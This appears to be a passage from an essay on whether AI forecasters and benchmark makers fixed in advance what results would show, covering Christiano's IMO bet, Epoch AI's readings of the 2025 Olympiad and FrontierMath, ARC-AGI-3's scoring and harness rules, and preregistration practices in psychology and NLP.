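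The result fits the second row of the table. AI reached gold in one of the four years, an outcome Christiano had given an 8% chance, but did not solve the hardest problem, which he had given 4%. By his own terms, he should have shifted his view by less than 25% to 40%, though he had not said how much less.

His detailed definition of the hardest problem mattered in 2024, when AlphaProof, a Google system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, solved problem 6. Because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 was the hardest under his rule, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. AlphaProof also took days, far beyond the time limit. Without a written rule, the two sides could have argued at length over whether solving problem 6 counted.

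A former silver medallist had warned in the comments that gold would be a noisy signal. He wrote that a specialised program might have scored 35 points out of 42 on the 2015 contest by solving everything except problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025, general-purpose models solved five of the six problems and failed problem 6, which was again combinatorics.

Settling a bet doesn't make anyone act on the result. After this one ended, a commenter admitted having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Michael Vassar, who took the other side of a separate bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, had asked his opponent how to get people to update after such bets. Christiano's table was one answer, because it showed readers what to update and roughly how much.

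### Epoch AI's reading of the 2025 Olympiad

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, made a different kind of commitment shortly before the contest by calling medals "a fickle metric" in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025). It called them fickle because the score needed for gold depends on how the human contestants do, and machines find different problems hard from people. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024 through a long, tedious analysis of cases, an approach few mathematicians would expect to work on most interesting problems.

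The essay therefore went through the possible results. Gold for AlphaProof might show nothing new, if the problems allowed that kind of grinding. Gold or silver for a language model would show that such models were getting better at proofs, which would help mathematicians but would not clearly have wider significance. A creative solution would be the most informative result, because it would suggest that models could go beyond their training in other fields too. One could judge creativity by comparing a machine's proof with the organisers' solution guide for markers. The 2024 guide had seven solutions to problem 6, none like AlphaProof's.

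A follow-up by the same author in August, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40, so the 2025 contest had no problem of the right difficulty to show whether language models had caught up. The follow-up found no creativity in the proofs. On problem 1, the models used paragraphs of algebra to prove a step that Chen proves in one sentence.

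The earlier essay shows that the follow-up mostly kept to standards set before the result, although a title like that, a few weeks after two gold medals, looks like a change of standard. The earlier essay had already given the warning about medals, and had also said that a poor result might just mean the problems were unusually hard for machines. The follow-up added one favourable point that was not on the list. Each model had only one submission and still produced five proofs without a logical gap, which showed that models could be reliable where no program can check the answer.

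However, one commitment was not kept. The first essay gave a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, and said that solving either problem would "at a minimum" be a leap forward in writing proofs. Both models solved problem 3, but the follow-up called the progress incremental and did not mention the forecast. There is a good excuse, since problem 3 is normally hard, but this one was rated 25 and could be solved by trying the obvious steps. Still, the essay had used a problem's position as a proxy for its difficulty, the mistake that Christiano's substitution rule was meant to avoid. If it had said "a problem that Chen rates 35 or higher", the forecast would have been right and the result would not have needed reinterpreting.

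*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that Google disclosed giving its model a collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems. Neither Christiano nor Epoch AI had said beforehand whether such help would matter. The help is a weak objection to the result, because human contestants get years of coaching.

### FrontierMath and its hardest tier

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a benchmark that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explained in *FrontierMath* that the problems are unpublished and typically take specialists hours or days. A program checks the answers. These are large numbers or other complicated objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems.

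Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, called the problems he saw "extremely challenging". He thought that solving them in the near term would take either an expert or someone like a graduate student working with an AI and algebra software. In interviews that Epoch AI published around the launch, he also doubted that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so".

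These are all forecasts of when something would happen. The benchmark's makers said less about what a high score would show. They described the benchmark as a step towards finding out whether AI has "research-level mathematical reasoning capabilities", but gave no score at which they would conclude that it does. They also conceded that solving its problems is not quite the same as constructing original proofs.

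The first big jump showed what that omission could lead to. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's main developer, was shocked and expected o3 to "crush the IMO". The essay's author was alarmed too, but decided after trying the smaller o3-mini, which scored nearly as well, that they had both overreacted. Glazer's expectation was specific enough to test, and the 2025 Olympiad supports the view that it was an overreaction, because none of the models already on sale reached gold. The Olympiad requires proofs, whereas FrontierMath requires a final answer, and the models had trained mostly on problems with short answers.

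In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, originally 50 problems that mathematicians drew from weeks of their own research. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of them for decades, but AI had solved them 14 months later.

| When | Model | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| 2026, revised problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% |
| 2026, revised problems | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% |
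| September 2026, revised problems | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The o4-mini score comes from Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, and the GPT-5 Pro score from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The other scores are in 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report on the day Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI did so because Astra had just solved the last remaining problem, which meant that every problem had been solved at least once by some model.

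When FrontierMath launched, a second review had found errors in about one problem in 20. By 2026 OpenAI was finding more errors than expected, and an audit led Epoch AI to correct 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and remove seven. A perfect mathematician might therefore have scored well below 100% on the original set. The errors hardly change what a 6% score means, but they would have mattered a great deal if models had stalled at 70% and people had tried to explain why.

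Contamination can't account for much of Astra's score, even though OpenAI funded much of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* acknowledges. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on the 41 problems that are not public, only three problems behind Astra. Another objection was that models find numerical shortcuts to the answer. Jay Pantone said that earlier models had done this but that Astra's solution to the problem he wrote was quite close to his own. That is only one problem, although it was the last to be solved.

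In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 unsolved conjectures from a list of Paul Erdős's problems and gave five models a budget of $300 each per problem to prove or disprove them in Lean. Astra settled two, and the other models settled none. This shows that near-perfect scores on Tier 4, where the answers are known, don't bring routine success on open problems at that budget. AI systems had already settled several famous open problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that companies announce successes and not failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". A companion benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), uses mathematicians' opinions to sort open problems by how significant a solution would be. If a problem's tier stays fixed after a model solves it, it is harder to dismiss the problem as minor.

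### When a score arrives and what it shows

Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly at mathematics than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but models had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

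Some forecasters did get FrontierMath right. In an early 2025 survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the end of that year was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Most respondents came from the audience of an AI newsletter and expected very rapid progress, so they were not a typical group. They were much less accurate about revenue, expecting the leading companies' combined annualised total to reach $16 billion when it actually reached $30.4 billion.

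The same analysis explains why a good forecast of a score can fail to resolve the larger disagreement. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects the same developments to take decades, disagree largely about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. They could agree on next year's FrontierMath score and still differ by decades on when those developments will happen, and the result wouldn't narrow that gap.

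Todd's worst miss involved both kinds of error. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. He says that he didn't expect FrontierMath to be saturated so fast, and that he also thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and real novelty. If S stands for saturation and O for solving an open problem, his 7% combined several judgements:

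P(O) = P(S) × P(O | S) + P(not S) × P(O | not S)

P(S) is a forecast of when a score will arrive, while P(O | S) is a commitment about what that score would show. He could have published P(O | S) separately, so that when Tier 4 was beaten, readers would have known what he was committed to believing about open problems. Christiano's 40% was a number of this kind, the probability of transformative AI by 2040 given a gold medal.

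Without such a number, it is hard to say whether an interpretation of a result was wrong. Just after the 2025 Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether the result meant that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. "Obviously not," he wrote, in a comment quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on his blog. Litt added that the remaining obstacles might fall soon, or might have fallen already. About sixteen months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news feed, reported that the proof was in Lean. Litt may still have been right that five Olympiad problems were poor evidence that such a proof was near. If he had said how likely he thought one was by the end of 2026, readers could have scored his forecast.

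## ARC-AGI-3: a reading published in March 2026 and tested by September

Few of the people who forecast scores in mathematics said what a high score would show. ARC Prize was more specific about its third test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, when the best models scored below 1%. It published a scoring formula, a definition of beating the test, and rules on which software a model could use. Less than six months later, a model scored 99.9%, and the argument that followed was largely about those rules.

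### Games without instructions

The earlier grid puzzles, including those that o3 solved in December 2024, give the solver all the examples at the start. ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of 135 small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out by playing what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels add new rules and still require the old ones. The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they wait for the player to move, so quick reactions don't help.

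*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the design. The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It tests companies' models on 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set, and reserves the other 55 for its contest. About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the foundation included a game only if at least two of them finished it.

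### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player takes to clear each level. Thinking between actions costs nothing. If a person cleared the level in *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the level's score in the March version was

min(1, h / a)²

In ARC Prize's example, the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, so the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. ARC Prize squared the ratio because an AI that took twice as many actions as a person would otherwise score 50%. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. The final score is the plain average of all the game scores.

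This makes a middling score hard to interpret. A model that clears the first three of five levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as a person typically needs. The model in the 1% example would therefore normally be stopped at around 50 actions and score nothing for the level.

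ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), used the headline comparison "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures are different measures, since the 100% means that some people finished every game, while the 0.26% comes from the formula. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April, lists 342 human attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) cleared every level. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on those games under the formula. Even by that estimate, the gap between people and models at launch was enormous.

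### What ARC Prize committed itself to

*ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the test as matching or exceeding human action efficiency on games the AI sees for the first time, averaged across all the private games. This target is more exact than the "somewhat arbitrary" 85% of 2024 because it is based on how people played.

ARC Prize also ruled that official scores would not use a harness, because a harness can contain its designer's ideas about how to play and ARC Prize wanted to measure only the model's intelligence. Every model would get the same short prompt and no tools, although a company's own system could use tools out of sight behind its API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. ARC Prize set up a separate community leaderboard for harnesses, but cautioned against reading any score on it as evidence of progress towards AGI.

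The evidence for this rule was thinner than ARC Prize suggested. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but stayed at 0.0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that success with a harness did not carry over to unseen games. But people finished BP35 less often than any other public game, in 2 of 14 attempts compared with 6 of 12 for TR87, so the difference may partly reflect difficulty. The Duke harness also let the model search its own history of moves with short programs. The jump on TR87 could therefore have come from better memory as well as a handcrafted strategy.

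In its broadest commitment, ARC Prize wrote that the whole series of tests measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. It defined human-level AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called the gap "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test as AI improves.

The paper did not spell out whether a system that beat ARC-AGI-3 would be AGI. Chollet answered that in an interview at launch, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. He said a near-perfect score would be a step in the right direction, "but you cannot say this is human level." In his view, solving the games properly, without brute force or training on millions of similar games, would take the ingredients of human intelligence, but on a very small scale, since a player learns for five or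 ten minutes and a person learns for decades.

ARC Prize's earlier preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, was less careful. It said that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" when an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans, but did not specify what the system would have to learn.

### The April change to the human baseline

In March, *h* was the second-lowest number of actions among the testers. In April ARC Prize replaced this with the median, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the best count out of reach however well someone played afterwards. It also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, because under the old cap a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still finish below 100%.

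Suppose the second-best tester clears a level in 10 actions and the median tester needs 15. The two versions score an AI as follows, leaving aside the limit on the number of actions:

| Actions the AI takes | Level score, March | Level score, April |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 115% |
| 15 | 44% | 100% |
| 20 | 25% | 56% |
| 30 | 11% | 25% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |

ARC Prize put the net effect at half a percentage point. The change makes almost no difference to the score of a model that can hardly play, but it can more than double the score of one that plays close to human level, so it made the test considerably easier to beat. The median is still a fairly demanding standard, because ARC Prize calculates it only from the players who completed the level.

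ARC Prize added that an AI score of 100% would mean the AI had matched the median on every level of every game. That does not follow from the new formula, because the higher cap lets a good level make up for a poor one. In a five-level game, scores of 115% on each of the first four levels offset a score of 70% on the last, where the AI would have used about 20% more actions than the median.

ARC Prize announced the change, gave its reasons, and made the standard easier for models to meet. No model was anywhere near a high score, so ARC Prize was not reinterpreting one after the fact. But "human-level" has meant something different since April, which matters to anyone who quotes the March definition of beating the test.

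### Sol's 7.8% and the missing memory

Scores at launch ranged from 0.00% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. OpenAI found Sol's score puzzling because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished a Pokémon game.

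OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, traced much of the trouble to how ARC Prize's software handled Sol's memory. After every action, the software threw away Sol's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part.

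One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 pictures. A median or good tester may take about 50 actions on a long level, so a model playing at human pace could reach the end of such a level without access to the pictures from its start.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction instead of deletion, summarising older material when the record got too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, not far below OpenAI's figure of 48% for the average tester, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. *When the harness decides success* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed.

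The loss of memory is an auxiliary task demand like those in the letter-string dispute. A human tester remembers what she was thinking one move ago. In April ARC Prize had written that people and AI received identical information and that neither had an advantage. The instructions were identical, but people could remember more of their own reasoning.

ARC Prize could have listed this rebuttal in March. *ARC-AGI-3* calls context management "a central challenge" and warns that a simple rolling window of observations soon fills the space a model has for its history. But the paper raises this problem in its description of the Duke harness, as something for agent designers to solve, and does not mention it as a reason the official scores might understate what a model can do.

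Chollet replied within days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings that weren't designed for ARC-AGI-3 and were available to every API customer. He conceded that there is a parity problem when companies use different settings, but he found this acceptable if the settings and cost were clearly reported. The original setup may not have been equal either, since ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

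The Decoder's headline repeats an unsupported comparison, because Sol's 38.3% was on the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% was on the semi-private ones. With ARC Prize's software, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, so the public games seem to have been easier for it. That agrees with the March paper, which described the private games as significantly harder. But by November, ARC Prize's testing policy described the public games as the harder set.

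### Astra's two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results from two harnesses. What ARC Prize had described in March as using no harness was now the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features to retain reasoning and compact long histories. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games (costs are to the nearest hundred dollars):

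| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the last two rows of the Standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. OpenAI's diagnosis offers a likely explanation. The Standard harness keeps the model's visible reply but discards its hidden reasoning. With hidden reasoning turned off, Astra has to do its working in the reply, which carries over to the next turn. At low effort, it does some of that working in the hidden reasoning, which is lost.

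The bottom row also helps separate the effects of the two settings that OpenAI had tested together. With reasoning off, there is no hidden reasoning to retain, yet the adapter raised the score by more than 60 percentage points. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled long histories. Each figure comes from a single run, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* used the same row to argue that the surrounding software mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That is correct for Astra, but the headline goes too far. Sol had similar help in July and scored only 38.3% on the public games. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which The Next Web rightly calls the like-for-like comparison. So the model improved a great deal under either condition,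 and the adapter removed an obstacle that had hidden part of the improvement.

The comparison that spread came from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, which put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had run with two changed settings, but not that Sol's score came from a run without them. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had repeated both numbers without a caveat. Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) reported both of Astra's scores on the day of the release.

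Astra's results also went against a prediction. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to finish a game would still need substantially more actions than a person, because it would explore less cleverly. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize reported this along with its earlier hypothesis, which it could easily have left out because the scoring formula did not depend on it. It now thought the hypothesis was true only of brute-force methods. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it tends to play about as efficiently as a person.

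Models from other companies then reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. A peculiarity of OpenAI's software is therefore unlikely to have produced the September result. The test is saturated at the top, but it still separates weaker models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. However, the list puts all these figures in one column, including Sol's from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter, so a reader can't tell how much of a low score is due to lost memory.

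### Two readings of 99.9%

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era because of the 99.9%. That overstates the role of one test, since the launch post lists ARC-AGI-3 among dozens of results in mathematics, programming, security and office work.

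ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and a step change in what frontier models can do, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It said it had made clear at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. It also noted that the test is narrow, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. Its co-founder Mike Knoop added that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

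ARC Prize's reading is better documented. In March, when scores were below 1%, Chollet said that even a near-perfect result would not be human level, and gave the games' small scale as the reason. Brockman's belief may be right, but it can't be checked against any score because he left the criterion to users.

Failing ARC Prize's small games can be proof that a system isn't AGI even if passing them wouldn't prove that it is, provided that passing is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. ARC Prize used the games this way in April. "We do not yet have AGI," it wrote of its human data. "This dataset is the receipt." But it took low scores as firm evidence of inability, and three months later OpenAI showed that they partly reflected the way ARC Prize's software handled memory.

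The preview page's sentence about declaring AGI is harder to defend. ARC Prize agreed that by the test's own measure Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity". Taken literally, the preview page would then imply that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize can reply that by learning efficiency it meant efficiency at learning any human skill, which is how the March paper defined AGI. But the preview page had presented the games as the first test to measure "human-like intelligence".

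### Which commitments held

| What ARC Prize had said | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An AI beats the test by matching human action efficiency on the private games | In April "human" changed from the second-best tester to the median, and Astra then reached that level with the adapter | Amended before the result |
| Official scores use no harness | Chollet accepted general-purpose settings in July, and ARC Prize reported both conditions from September | Amended after Sol's result, before Astra's |
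| Scores from harnesses built for the test are not evidence of progress towards AGI | ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness with code tools, and attributed the results to the model and its tools combined | Kept |
| A near-perfect score would not be human-level intelligence | ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI | Kept |
| Official scores discount systems specially prepared for the test | Nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on | Never precise enough to test |
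| AGI arrives when a system matches human learning efficiency | Astra did so in these games, and ARC Prize said this was not enough | Never precise enough to test |
| No official run may cost more than $10,000 | All 12 Astra runs cost more | Not kept |

Two of these verdicts need qualifying. The March definition covers all the private games, but Astra played only the semi-private half because ARC Prize doesn't send the other half to outside companies. ARC Prize also compared Astra's action counts only with the median player's. Astra used about half as many, so it probably beat the second-best tester on many levels too, but the announcement gives no score on the March scale.

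The spending limit matters less to the meaning of the score, but it shows how a rule can lapse unnoticed. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had already warned that a full evaluation might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Yet the testing policy still contained the $10,000 limit in November, and the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still said that it showed only systems below that cost. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt. ARC Prize didn't use this difference to deny that Astra had reached human efficiency. That argument would have been weak, because ARC Prize had decided in March to measure efficiency in actions alone.

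Special preparation is the most serious gap. Chollet's condition in March was that a model solve the games without training on millions of similar ones, and ARC Prize believed that such training had already helped models on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Such training is harder to do for ARC-AGI-3 because the private games differ from the public ones. But OpenAI's assurance that its changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3" covers only the two settings in the harness, not Astra's training. ARC Prize had promised to discount special preparation only "to the extent possible", and never said what evidence would lead it to discount a score.

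The harness rule is where ARC Prize looks most open to the charge of moving the goalposts, but also where it has its best defence. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best ideas from harness research, if they were general enough, would end up behind the API. Its example was step-by-step prompting, which began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Retained reasoning and compaction fit this pattern well, since OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, and any developer could turn them on.

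If OpenAI had applied the two settings to every request by default, the March rule would have allowed the 99.9% without amendment, because it accepted whatever a company did behind its interface. The rule depended on which side of the interface the software was on, which has little to do with intelligence. Chollet's revised rule depends on whether someone made the software for the test, which is much closer to ARC Prize's stated reason for banning harnesses. He stated the revised rule five weeks before Astra came out. Kane's standard requires a revision prompted by one result to be tested on new data, and Astra provided that test.

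The prediction weakens ARC Prize's warning about the community leaderboard. If general ideas from harnesses later become part of models, a high score there is some evidence of what models will soon do unaided. But the prediction has no date and offers no way to tell in advance which ideas are general. Many harness ideas are of little use. *When the harness decides success* describes a contest entrant who added layers one at a time to an existing harness and found that almost none improved the score.

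ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the stricter condition, the Standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. Astra's score of 62.7% was compatible with that claim. The Standard harness is a fair test of note-taking, but people never have to play under that condition, so a model's shortfall on it is no longer a clean comparison with people.

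### What could refute a residual gap

ARC Prize's claim that a gap remains can mean two things. It can mean that AI falls short of people on a particular version of the test, which a single score can refute. Astra's score did so, at least for a model with its memory intact. The claim can also mean that AI still falls short of people in some way that the next version will measure. No score on an existing test can refute this second meaning, because ARC Prize has defined the gap as whatever is left after AI has passed.

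Only a failure to build the next test could count against the second claim. Chollet's December 2024 criterion for AGI works the same way. The claim is not empty, because ARC Prize could have failed each time it set out to find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It succeeded in March 2026, but it has set no limit on the search, and neither did Chollet in 2024.

How long each test lasts is some evidence of how the search is going. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. Models passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 about 15 months after its release, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months. If this continues, tests will soon take longer to design than models take to beat them. That would make the gap much harder to demonstrate, though it would not prove that the gap had closed.

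A claim that could fail would need a date and some numbers. ARC Prize might say that by the end of 2027 it will have published a set of tasks that most untrained adults complete within an hour and on which no generally available model, with its maker's normal settings, scores above 20%. If it didn't publish such a set by then, readers would know the claim had failed. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) instead treats the ARC tests as diagnostic references, not as a definition of reasoning. On that view, a saturated version has served its purpose, but its saturation doesn't show whether AGI has arrived.

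For its next test, ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design. Ordinary people are not good at either. A model that failed such a test might fall short of the best scientists and engineers, but its failure would not show a gap between AI and what almost anyone can learn to do, which is what the series set out to measure.

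## Studies that fixed the reading of their results in advance

ARC Prize published how it would interpret ARC-AGI-3 results before any model did well, but it was free to amend its own rules. Psychology has a stricter arrangement, in which reviewers approve a study's plan and a journal holds the researchers to it. In 2026, several language model researchers made similar commitments.

### Registered Reports

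Most journals decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, and they prefer positive ones. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites evidence that 98% of positive antidepressant trials get published, compared with 48% of negative ones. For a Registered Report, the journal decides before the researchers collect any data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, reviewers assess the question and the plan. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. The researchers can make only minor changes after that, and they need the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

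PCI Registered Reports, a community of researchers that reviews such plans independently of any journal, also checks that a plan links each question and hypothesis to an analysis and to a "contingent interpretation given different outcomes". Authors can set this out in a table with a row for each question. PPLS Open Research's *OpenResearch RegisteredReports* shows the columns, which run from the question and hypothesis through the sampling and analysis plans to the interpretation of each outcome. In the community's template, authors also state which theory the outcomes could show to be wrong. For their shuffled alphabets, Hodel and West would have named Webb's claim that GPT-3 could solve analogy problems in general. They would also have had to write down beforehand what it would mean if students failed the puzzles too.

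The main evidence that Registered Reports work comes from Scheel and colleagues (2021), who compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary papers from the same outlets. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports that 56% of the primary findings in the Registered Reports were negative, compared with 4% in the ordinary papers. That difference, roughly 40 of 71 against 6 of 152, is far too large to be due to chance.

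The gap has several possible causes, which the comparison doesn't separate. Journals could no longer reject papers for negative results, authors could no longer adjust a hypothesis to fit the data, and some authors may have chosen the format for hypotheses they already doubted. The comparison also measures how often hypotheses failed, not whether authors kept to the interpretation they had registered.

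Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and about equal for novelty, which weakens the concern that the format produces dull research. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, found that a parapsychology journal had tried a version of the format as early as the 1970s. They compared 17 years of the journal's registered and unregistered papers and described the apparent improvement as circumstantial evidence.

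An advance plan is much less useful if nobody compares it with the finished paper. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes how Goldacre and colleagues checked reports of medical trials against the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. They found that many reports in leading journals had switched outcomes, even though the journals officially endorsed a rule against it. Some of those journals were reluctant to print letters pointing out the mismatch. Registered Reports are less exposed to this problem because editors approve the plan before they receive the finished paper.

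### The argument in language research

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, observed that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) rarely discussed preregistration. They drafted questions that a plan should answer for different kinds of study. They also argued for Registered Reports, which they thought would better support slow, careful research.

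*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) discussed in reply whether the field should require preregistration at all. It drew on a similar debate in epidemiology, another field that mostly analyses data and rarely runs trials. A language researcher can download a public test set, run a dozen models on it in an afternoon, and register a plan the next morning. The plan's date therefore doesn't prove that the researcher hadn't seen the results, as it would in a drug trial, where there is no data until patients have taken the drug.

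Requiring every study to register a plan could also do harm. Much of the field advances by trying changes and keeping those that help, and researchers who had to name a hypothesis first might stick to safe ones. These are good reasons not to impose the requirement, but they are weaker when people will cite a result as evidence that machines can or can't reason, because a claim like that needs a test that could have contradicted it.

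### Sentences written before the result

In most plans, researchers fix the analysis but leave the wording of the conclusion open. Panossian's *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) fixed the wording too. It tested whether the layout of a text affects how language models turn a psychological theory into a program. Panossian presented statements of five theories either as connected sentences or as labelled lines specifying what to hold fixed, what to change and how the output must respond. Two OpenAI models then wrote 320 programs from these texts. Panossian hypothesized that labelled lines would make the two models' programs behave more alike.

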